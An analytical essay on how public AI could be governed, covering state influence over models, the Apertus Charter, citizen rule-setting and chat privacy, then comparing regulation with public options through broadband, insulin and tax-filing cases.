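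Supporters of public AI tend to assume that the public would be in charge. An essay from Aspen Digital, part of an American think tank, suggests that public AI "could be guided by national values", which leaves open who defines them. If ministers do, the public may not be in control, because ministers represent whoever won the last election and the public includes everyone who voted against them. Cominassi and Bani distinguish public AI, the capacity, from democratic AI, which concerns who governs it and how. They want elections to settle its purpose. An election is a good way to decide whether to fund a chatbot, but a bad way to decide what it tells people before the next election. The governing party should be willing to accept the same arrangement even if it expects to lose; otherwise the arrangement isn't fair.

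### What governments already do to models

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order that limits which language models federal agencies may buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy, and "ideologically neutral", meaning its developer has not deliberately built partisan judgements into its answers. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no ideology of the right.

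There is a reasonable case for the order, since a government is entitled to decide what it buys. In 2024 Google had to pause Gemini's ability to draw people after it produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order also says the government should hesitate to regulate how private models work outside federal purchasing. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

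Russell Vought, the president's budget director, issued the detailed rules in December 2025. His memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. MeriTalk reports that the requirements apply regardless of how an agency uses the model. Suppliers must measure and disclose political bias in their own models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model’s political bias*. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The standard contract clause of October 2026 went further by letting officials make their own assessment.

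The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The order is a purchasing rule and anyone may still publish or use any model, so "censorship" is a strong word for it. But companies have a financial reason to train one model for all their customers, so a rule for federal buyers could affect everyone else. The officials who judge whether a model is neutral work for the president, and a later president could keep the procedure but forbid a different ideology instead of DEI.

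China regulates content directly. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce material that incites people to subvert the state. Developers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. To test a model under the accompanying technical standard, a developer keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions.

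These rules bind private companies as well as public bodies, so private ownership alone does not protect a model from politics. They also affect people abroad who download Chinese models. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer them, which it could do only because DeepSeek had published the model's parameters.

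### Who appoints, who pays and who can dismiss

Democracies have long experience of paying for institutions that ministers are not supposed to direct. The table compares three of them with Apertus.

| Institution | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Ministers choose the chair; the board chooses the director-general, who runs it | Mostly households, through a licence fee that ministers set | The board, in the director-general's case |
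| European Central Bank | EU leaders, for one eight-year term | The bank, from its own income and capital | The EU's highest court |
| Apertus | ETH Zurich and EPFL | Mainly the Swiss government, through the ETH Board | The two universities, as employers |
| CERN | A council of 25 member states | The member states, according to national income | Two thirds of the member states |

The BBC's charter guarantees its editorial independence, and its journalists regularly embarrass governments of both parties. In 2003 one of its reporters accused the government of exaggerating intelligence about Iraq's weapons. The judge who led the inquiry largely sided with the government, and the BBC's chair and director-general resigned, but ministers did not take control of the newsroom.

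Ministers have found it easier to put pressure on the BBC through its funding. In 2015 they made it take over the cost of free licences for people over 75, which was expected to reach about £750 million a year. In 2022 they froze the licence fee for two years while prices were rising fast. The BBC's charter also expires at the end of 2027, so it has to negotiate its future with politicians it reports on.

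American public broadcasting had a safeguard against political pressure. Congress normally approved its funding two years ahead, so politicians angry about a programme could not cut the money off at once. In July 2025, after Trump had accused public broadcasters of bias, Congress took back $1.1 billion that it had already approved. The corporation that distributed the money voted in January 2026 to dissolve itself. A public chatbot would be more vulnerable to cuts, because somebody has to pay for the chips it runs on every day that people use it. A government could influence its managers through the threat of a budget cut, without interfering directly in its answers.

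Central banks avoid this problem by earning their own income. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve only one term, so they have no reason to seek favor in the hope of reappointment. The governors of national central banks also have legal protection. When Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the country's central bank governor from his duties in 2018, the EU court overturned the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. Such protection depends heavily on courts and law outside the bank. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, after a decree had made it easier to remove them. Fixed terms would also protect the commissioners in Senator Sanders's bill, though party leaders in Congress would draw up the lists of candidates.

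Unlike a chatbot, a central bank has a narrow and measurable job. The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, the Bank of England chooses the interest rate, and anyone can check the result. There is no similar measure of whether an answer about immigration is fair. One part of the British law is still worth copying. In an economic emergency, ministers may overrule the Bank, but only through a public order that lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. They have never used this power. A public AI service could have the same rule, so that no minister could change the system prompt in secret.

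In university projects, academics run the work, so ministers don't control the model directly, and people seem to like this arrangement. In a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center found that 57% trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, against 42% for the Swiss authorities. Residents who took part in a public dialogue run by Cambridge University also valued the university's independence from both government and companies. Universities ran both exercises, so participants may have spoken more favourably of them out of politeness.

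A government that funds academic research can also threaten researchers' independence by withholding the money. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected demands that included outside checks on the political balance of its staff and students. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was unlawful, and the administration appealed. Harvard could afford to fight because it has the largest endowment of any university. A small team that depends on one grant and one public supercomputer might quietly adjust its model instead.

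Multi-country bodies make it harder for any one government to interfere. At CERN, a government that wanted to remove the director-general would need 16 others to agree, and the founding treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any state. Tan and colleagues cite CERN, the European Research Council and the World Wide Web Consortium as evidence that public AI can resist capture by politicians or special interests. All three are well insulated from any single government, but none of them answers voters' questions about politics. CERN's members can also act politically when they agree, as they did when the laboratory ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the war in Ukraine. A citizen who disliked a shared model's answers would have to persuade many governments to change it, so the arrangement protects the model from ministers but also weakens the public's influence over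 it.

### How the Apertus Charter works

None of these institutions lets citizens decide directly what a model should do. The Apertus Charter, first published as the Swiss AI Charter in August 2025, at least lets them read the model's principles. Its 11 articles cover subjects such as accuracy, preventing harm, privacy and keeping humans in control. Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain that the project team wrote the charter, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus.

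The team then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, average agreement across the articles was 97.3%. The lowest was 92.6%, for an article barring the model from giving licensed professional advice. This is weaker support than it sounds, because respondents judged a finished text and few people will oppose "clear, accurate, and useful responses". When asked to rank the articles, respondents put verified facts and sound reasoning first. The article on collective decision-making, perhaps the most distinctively Swiss, ranked near the bottom.

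Some clauses in that article are more political than they look. Under one, the model should encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts", and under another it should prefer local and decentralised solutions. If a voter asks whether Switzerland should close its nuclear power stations next year, a model that follows the Charter will lean towards caution, and a campaigner for rapid closure could fairly say it has taken a side. The ethicist Ning Wang observes in SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought* that transparency can expose such political choices but cannot settle them.

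To apply the Charter in training Apertus, the team first used another model to sort about 453,000 prompts into ordinary and controversial ones. Its labels matched those of human volunteers 73% of the time, and the volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the prompts they checked. The model labeled about 16% of the prompts controversial. Several models then wrote answers to these prompts, and a judge model used the Charter to score each answer from 1 to 9.

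Training then rewarded each answer according to how it ranked against ten answers the team had collected from Apertus itself for the same prompt. The reward was the fraction of those ten that the new answer matched or beat, so an answer that scored at least as well as eight of them got 0.8. Training made answers like that more likely. For ordinary prompts, a general-purpose scoring model scored the answers instead.

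The judge for the first version, which had to interpret Swiss constitutional values, was Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, a Chinese company that must follow China's content rules. A Swiss voter might well have preferred another judge, though this doesn't prove that the scores were skewed. By 2026, according to Schlag, various open-weight models were scoring the answers, still without direct human feedback.

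The Charter changes the model's behaviour, as the rise in agreement scores for version 1.5 showed. But good principles do not remove everything a model has learned from the web. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that the first version of Apertus reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems.

Openness makes the Charter somewhat easier to enforce against a meddling government. If ministers pressed the operator of an official Apertus service to soften its answers about them, anyone with enough computing power could run the published parameters with the published system prompt, ask the same questions and compare the answers. Language models vary their wording, so one odd answer would prove little, but a consistent difference over several hundred questions would be hard to attribute to chance. This check could reveal changes to the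 service, but not a bias that the developers had built into the parameters.

Users and voters still have no formal say, which is the weak point. The team did say in 2025 that it planned to invite other institutions and communities to refine the Charter.

### Letting citizens write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a more open method in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample resembled the adult population in age, sex, income and region, though the organisers screened for some familiarity with AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

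Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported. They scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, which stops a large group from outvoting a small one. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 65% of each group agrees with scores about 0.42 and ranks higher.

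Anthropic edited the winning statements into a set of principles, which overlapped with its own by about half, and trained two otherwise similar models, one on each set. The models did equally well at language and mathematics, people found them equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, including disability and physical appearance. So public input can change a model without making it worse, although most of the measured changes were small.

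The scoring method left out a proposal to put the needs of marginalised communities first, and another to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about them. Consensus works well for rules that hardly anyone disputes, but a national chatbot would face disputed questions every day, and somebody would still have to decide how it should handle them.

In a later exercise, OpenAI made those decisions itself. It reported in August 2025 that it had asked just over 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to contentious requests, and had compared their choices with its own rules for model behaviour. It changed some rules where people disagreed with it, but declined to let its models write political material tailored to particular groups because it feared targeted manipulation. That may have been the right decision, but it shows that participants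 had only an advisory role.

Other recent exercises allowed more time for discussion. After the Swiss survey, the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva brought 40 citizens together for four days in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that they produced 20 proposals. The 40 came from survey respondents who had expressed interest, so people who dislike politics or cannot spare four days were probably missing. Even if the panel had been perfectly random, a minority making up 2% of the population would have had a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of having no members on it.

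The Cambridge dialogue covered councils' use of AI, and its participants came closest to addressing the problem of political control. ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026) reports that 95 Cambridgeshire residents took part online from November 2025, and 29 of them then met in person. In May 2026, 26 returned to question the researchers behind six real projects, including one that digitises old planning maps and one that predicts when social housing will need repairs. The residents' views had already helped set the criteria for choosing those projects. This gave them more influence than most consultations do, though they did not train or test a model.

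Participants agreed that AI should not reflect a council's political allegiances, and some wanted a binding charter whose main principles an incoming party could not change. Some also wanted an independent auditor with the power to enforce standards, but they distrusted Britain's existing water and energy regulators. One suggested a permanent committee that would include local people with no party ties, who would be paid for their time so that nobody lost out by serving.

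A public AI system's charter would be better protected if changes to it were slow and public. An elected council could propose an amendment, a citizens' panel could examine it, and the amendment could take effect only after the next election. Banning changes altogether would go too far, because residents in 2046 would be bound by decisions made in 2026. On questions that deeply divide the public, the panel could also choose between draft answers and publish its votes and reasons. Ministers could still try to influence who sits on the panel, so an independent body would have to choose its members by lot.

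### What happens to the conversations

Even a neutral assistant would be dangerous if officials could read what people asked it. Developers want these conversations to improve their models, and commercial services often use them by default. According to Mistral's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*, the French company trains on conversations from its Vibe assistant unless the user opts out, but opts business customers out by default. Tan and colleagues argue that people who use such services for free may be giving their data in return.

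Proton's Lumo shows that a developer can get feedback without reading everything users write, since the Apertus team receives only the comments that users volunteer. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the chats stay under "zero-access encryption", which means Proton stores them in a form only the user can unlock. Voluntary feedback can still be plentiful. If a million people each asked two questions a day and commented on one answer in 200, the team would get 10,000 comments a day. But most would come from people who like giving feedback, so developers would learn less about everyone else.

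Even if saved chats are encrypted, a government could order the operator to start copying users' questions, because the computer running the model normally needs each question in readable form, at least briefly, to answer it. Proton's *Lumo Privacy Policy* promises to collect as little information about users as possible, but places the service under Swiss law. In 2021 a Swiss legal order forced Proton to begin recording the internet address of a French climate activist who used its email service. The contents of the activist's emails stayed encrypted, but a chatbot operator might not be able to protect the contents of chats in the same way.

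Logs kept for a harmless reason can later be used for other purposes. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted evidence. The order applied for months to people who had nothing to do with the case. The safest course is therefore not to create logs, and the law could make this the default for a public service, with short exceptions for security faults.

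A public service could also separate people's names from their questions. One organisation would check that someone was entitled to use the service and issue them digital tokens. Another would run the model and accept the tokens without learning who held them. With suitable cryptography, the two organisations could not match a token to a person even if they worked together. Officials could still identify someone who typed in their own name or described their job in detail, and the service would need to protect internet addresses separately.

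If the operator deletes everything, a person who received harmful advice may lack the evidence needed to complain. The operator could give each user a digitally signed copy of the question, the answer and the model's version number, and keep no copy itself. The user could show this copy to an ombudsman or a court. Auditors could check for political bias without reading anyone's private chats by sending their own test questions through ordinary accounts.

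Anonymous tokens would also make it harder to cut off critics, because an operator that doesn't know who is asking cannot single out a journalist. The operator could still block topics or refuse to issue tokens, so people would need a right of appeal to someone outside the government. If the model's parameters were public, a banned newspaper could also run its own copy, but it would have to pay for the chips. Bajour already runs its own copy of Apertus.

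## Would regulating private AI companies work better?

Running a public chatbot with independent boards, citizens' panels and anonymous accounts is complicated. A government could avoid this by leaving AI to private companies and passing laws about how they behave. These laws would cover the services people already use, and taxpayers would pay mainly for enforcement. Ministers would have no government system prompt to tamper with, though China's content rules show that regulators can also shape the answers a private company's chatbot gives.

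### What the law can require

The simplest laws concern safety and transparency, such as the EU AI Act's requirement for training-data summaries. Such laws can expose a careless company, but they do nothing to stop one from overcharging its customers or shutting out a rival.

Competition law can address market power, but slowly. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it works case by case and only after the harm has happened. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won its first ruling in August 2024, by which time OpenAI had gone from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

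Sitaraman and Narechania would rather set rules in advance, as American law has long done for railways, electricity and telephones. The bluntest rule is structural separation, which stops the owner of an essential service from owning businesses that depend on it. American law once barred railways from owning coal companies whose coal they carried, because a railway that owned mines could charge rival mines ruinous rates. In AI, separation could require Amazon, Google and Microsoft to split their cloud businesses from their models. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) calls this "a Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. The rule is easy to enforce because regulators only have to check whether a company owns the forbidden business. But a company that designs its data centres and models together may run both more cheaply, and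 separation would lose that saving.

A neutrality rule, which is milder, lets a company own both businesses but makes it treat outside customers as well as its own products. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) bases its case on Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant ran by default on Anthropic's Claude. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the start-up's access. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help their main competitor, but the company also sold its own coding assistant. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that the proposed rule would have prevented this by barring providers from discriminating between similar customers on access, speed, cost or quality, except for reasons such as security or unlawful activity.

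The rule matters most if customers have few alternatives. According to figures Ramzanali and Rajan cite from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023, so customers evidently can switch. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of temporary monopolies can still do lasting damage. They are probably right about start-ups, which may not survive the months it takes to move a product to another model.

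A neutrality rule does not lower prices, since a provider could comply by doubling its price for everyone. A regulator could set prices instead. The usual method lets a company earn *R* = *O* + *K*/*L* + *rK* in its first year, where *O* is its running costs, *K* its investment, *L* the number of years the investment will last and *r* a fair rate of return. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on training a model and the regulator allows a 10% return. If the model will last five years, the company may collect $3 billion on top of its running costs. If it will last one year, the company may collect $11 billion. Engineers can estimate the life of a power station, but nobody knows roughly how long a model will last, and the company has an incentive to predict a short life.

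Technology executives object that rules of this kind would let China take the lead in AI. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) quote the former Google chief Eric Schmidt as saying, "China's not busy stopping things because of regulation." They reply that Bell Labs, one of the most inventive laboratories in American history, belonged to AT&T, a heavily regulated telephone monopoly. This example shows that regulation and invention can coexist, but not that regulation caused the inventions. AT&T also faced no foreign rival for its customers.

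### What regulation leaves undone

Tan and colleagues argue that regulation is essential but insufficient, because it can stop a company from doing harm but does little to ensure that everyone gets a service they can use. The second claim is slightly too strong, since utility law often includes a duty to serve. Regulators have let electricity companies charge city customers a little more so that remote farms, which cost more to connect, can pay a normal price. A government could likewise order AI companies to offer a free basic service or support a minority language.

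Such an order works only on a company that wants to stay in the market. A company would probably comply in the United States or the EU, but it might leave a country the size of Iceland. Even if it complied, it would still decide how to build the service and have little reason to do more than the order required.

Regulation also gives officials less practical experience than running a system does. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a government with its own AI engineers can tell whether a contractor's product is good and its price fair. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), which compares public programmes in nine countries, finds that outsourcing is the fastest way for a government to get AI but can leave it knowing too little to bargain well. A regulator could hire the same engineers without running a service, and they would understand the technology, but they would have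 to take the companies' word for much of what it costs.

### How a public option would work

The legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott set out the general theory in their 2019 book *The Public Option*. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Public Options Tool Kit* quotes them as saying that a public option provides an important service at a reasonable cost alongside private options. Public libraries and the post office are examples. Sitaraman now directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which wants to apply the theory to cloud computing and data.

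Sitaraman and Narechania expect a public service to stop private companies from raising prices or letting quality slip, while private competition keeps the public service from becoming lazy. They also expect the public service to reach people whom companies neglect, as a public grocery store can in a rural area with no other shop. Regulators could also inspect a public AI service's accounts and compare private companies' costs with its own. A Jotwell review of the book connects this to "yardstick competition", in which a regulator judges one company's costs by those of similar companies.

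The effect on prices depends on whether users see the public service as a substitute. A private company can charge a user up to the price of the public service plus whatever extra the user thinks the private one is worth. If the public service costs $6 a month, someone who sees no difference will pay a private company no more than $6, while someone who values its better model at $25 extra will pay up to $31.

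A public option can raise private prices. Suppose a company has 100 customers, each of whom costs it $5 a month. Sixty are casual users who would pay up to $20, and 40 are professionals who would pay up to $28. The company does best by charging everyone $20, which earns it a monthly profit of $1,500. Then a public service opens at $6. Casual users find it just as good, but professionals can't use it for their work. The company would make $100 by matching the $6 price, but $920 by giving up the casual users and charging the professionals $28. If it raises its price, each casual user saves $14 a month by switching to the public service, and each professional pays $8 more.

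Something like this happened in Chile, where local governments opened public pharmacies. *The Economics of the Public Option*, a study in the *American Economic Review*, found that the public pharmacies sold the same drugs at a third of private pharmacies' prices but offered lower-quality service. Private pharmacies raised their prices, which hurt the customers who stayed with them. Nationwide, public pharmacies would still reduce consumers' yearly spending on drugs, but only by 1.6%.

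Public AI would probably also limit private prices for some jobs but not others. Apertus translates official Swiss documents about as well as a stronger general model, so a public translation service could limit what companies charge for that job. A public coding assistant would put no pressure on prices, because public models are much worse at programming than private ones.

People may also ignore a good public service because they never compare it with the alternatives. *The Irony of Health Care's Public Option*, a chapter on American health insurance, argues that a public plan should not depend on people choosing it whenever it is the best option. A government could, for instance, make a public assistant the default in schools and job centres. That would bring in users quickly but also increase the political dangers described in the previous section.

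### What happened with broadband

Hundreds of American towns have built their own broadband networks, often because private companies offered slow or expensive connections. Berkman Klein Center's *Community-Owned Fiber Networks* (2018) collected the advertised prices of 40 such networks in late 2015 and 2016. It compared the cheapest plan that met the federal definition of broadband with the cheapest such plan from a private competitor. According to the industry blog IP Carrier (2018), the public network was cheaper in 23 places, by 2.9% to 50%, and more expensive in four. Private companies often advertised a low first-year price that later rose sharply, while most public networks kept their prices steady.

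Newer figures on speed are more mixed. Broadband Breakfast's *Larger Municipal Networks Outperforming on Upload Speeds* (2026) reports on the testing company Ookla's study of 14 of the largest public networks. Eight had faster uploads than their local competitors, but only one had faster downloads. Fierce Network's *Ookla* adds that public networks are slower than big private fibre companies such as AT&T for both uploads and downloads. The sample is slightly biased towards public ownership because it could not include networks that had gone bust.

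Some municipal fibre networks failed financially or came close. Provo in Utah spent about $39 million on a network and sold it to Google in 2013 for one dollar, leaving residents to repay the debt. *Hiding the Subsidy (2021)*, a paper critical of municipal networks, cites a 2017 study by Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania, which found financial distress was common among them. The paper also warns that a subsidised public network may deter private companies from entering a town. Community Networks' *Fiber Fallacy*, a rebuttal from supporters, disputes Yoo's methods and says his study had telecom industry backing.

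The savings look modest beside a loss like Provo's. The Technology Policy Institute's *Berkman Center Report Neither Useful for Policy Nor Generalizable for Consumers* cites a saving of $38 to $124 a year for each subscriber. Even at $124, 10,000 subscribers would take 31 years to save $39 million. This calculation leaves out customers who stay with a private company, so it understates the benefit wherever public competition lowers that company's prices. The institute accepts that a public network can cover its costs, and that the one in Lafayette, Louisiana, may do so, but it stresses the risk to a town that borrowed more than $100 million.

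### What happened with insulin

California sells medicines under its own brand, CalRx. In January 2026 it began offering a long-acting insulin at a recommended price of no more than $55 for five pens, as the Office of the Governor of California (2025) had announced. Pharmacies pay $45, according to CalRx (2025). HealthDay's *California to Launch Insulin for Just $11 a Pen* (2025) reports that the state invested $100 million and took nearly three years to get from plan to launch. Bloomberg Government's *California to Get Low-Cost Insulin Products in 2026 After Delays* (2025) says the launch followed months of delays.

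Biocon, an Indian company, already made this insulin. A non-profit called Civica distributes it under the CalRx label while working on its own version. California started with an existing product, much as AI Singapore adapts other developers' models.

CalRx's insulin passes the substitution test almost perfectly. Regulators class it as interchangeable with Lantus, the leading brand, so patients can switch without a new prescription. But prices had already fallen by the time it arrived, and in 2023 Eli Lilly began selling its own interchangeable version at $92 for five pens. CalRx's pack is $37 cheaper than Lilly's, so patients would have to buy 2.7 million packs to save the $100 million that the state invested. Someone who injects 40 units a day uses about ten packs a year, so that is enough to treat 270,000 such patients for a year. This comparison is harsh on CalRx, because the $100 million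 is also meant to produce Civica's own insulin.

Regulation probably contributed more to the earlier price cuts. From January 2024, the US government removed a cap on the rebates that drug makers owe Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, when they raise prices faster than inflation. Without the cap, keeping the old prices would have become very expensive for drug makers. Civica had announced its plans in 2022, so the prospect of a cheap competitor may also have helped.

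### Why AI is a harder case

A public AI service would have to keep replacing its product just to remain a substitute, whereas a fibre cable stays useful for decades and this type of insulin has been on sale since 2000.

A public service would also have to cope with falling prices. Suppose it buys chips and sets a price of $1 per million tokens for five years, while private companies charge $1.50. If private prices halve every year, they will drop below the public price after seven months and reach about five cents by the end of the five years. A service that rents chips on short contracts could lower its price sooner, but it would lose the security of owning them.

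Flat fees are also riskier for AI than for broadband, where streaming an extra film costs the network very little. Suppose a typical user's requests cost a public service $5 a month and a programmer's cost $200. A $10 fee covers the typical user, but if one user in 20 is a programmer, the average cost is $14.75 and the service loses $4.75 a month per account. It would have to limit use or charge by the token, as OpenAI now charges American agencies.

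Private chatbots are often already free for ordinary users, so a public one can't undercut them on price. It would have to compete on privacy or on support for languages that companies serve badly, and those may be good reasons to build one.

### Slow projects and political capture

Critics of public AI expect it to be late and over budget, and to serve whoever has the best lobbyists. They often cite HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, where six people managed to enrol on the first day in October 2013. Sitaraman and Pascal blame the government's habit of contracting out such work. A small team of engineers had the site working properly within about two months, which supports their view that governments need engineers on staff.

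Tax software is a closer comparison with AI. In 2002 the US tax agency agreed not to build its own filing service, and in return companies offered free versions to most taxpayers. By 2018, fewer than 3% of those eligible were using them. In 2024 the agency piloted its own free service, Direct File. The pilot cost $24.6 million for 140,803 tax returns, or $175 each, but only about $17 of that was running costs, so the cost per return would have fallen sharply as more people joined. Nearly 300,000 people used it in 2025. The Trump administration then cancelled it, a decision that tax software companies welcomed. Opponents can therefore end a public service even when it works.

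Regulators can be captured too. Phenomenal World (2026) reports that Samuel Insull, who ran a large American electricity business, argued in 1910 that companies should accept state regulation to prevent cities from taking them over. By 1933 the industry had its own trade association to influence new laws. Insull's argument also shows that the threat of public ownership can make companies accept rules they would otherwise fight.

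Tan and colleagues call the worry about inefficiency valid, but reply that governments already spend money on AI and could spend it in ways that serve the public better, and that non-profits could run some of the services. Using non-profits would reduce the dependence on ministries, but the services would still need public money every year. Public services have generally done better when they sell a stable product to people who need it anyway, and worse when a town borrows heavily on a hopeful forecast of subscriber numbers. A national chatbot would be more like the second case.

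### What $100 million a year would buy

A government could spend $100 million a year on regulators, on a public AI service or on helping people pay for private AI services. The table assumes round numbers for salaries and subscriptions, and uses Amazon's rate of $2.36 per chip-hour. It gives a range for the public service because the section on public computers has two estimates of chatbot use.

| Use of the money | Assumed cost | What it buys |
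|---|---|---|
| Regulators | $250,000 a year per specialist, including overheads | 400 specialists |
| Public service | $20 million for staff, the rest for chips | Computing for 5 to 40 million people |
| Subsidies to users | $20 a month per subscription | Subscriptions for about 417,000 people |

Subsidies reach the fewest people but give them the best models. Sitaraman and Alstott stress the risk that subsidies can push prices up and that the companies that profit from them will fight to keep them, according to a review published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Both accept that vouchers suit some purposes, such as food. Vouchers would suit AI best if they went to a small group with a clear need, such as disabled people who rely on a model to read or speak.

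The public service reaches many more people, but with a weaker model, and the figure assumes that someone else has paid to train it. Regulators don't provide a chatbot, but their work can affect every customer. If 100 million people paid $20 a month and regulation lowered the price by 1%, customers would save $240 million a year. It is hard to know, though, whether a lower price would still cover the company's costs.

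Even a tenth of the budget, $10 million, would rent about 480 chips for a year. That is too few to lower anyone's prices but enough to measure what different models cost to run. A separate agency should operate the chips, so that the regulator has no service of its own to favour over the companies it oversees.
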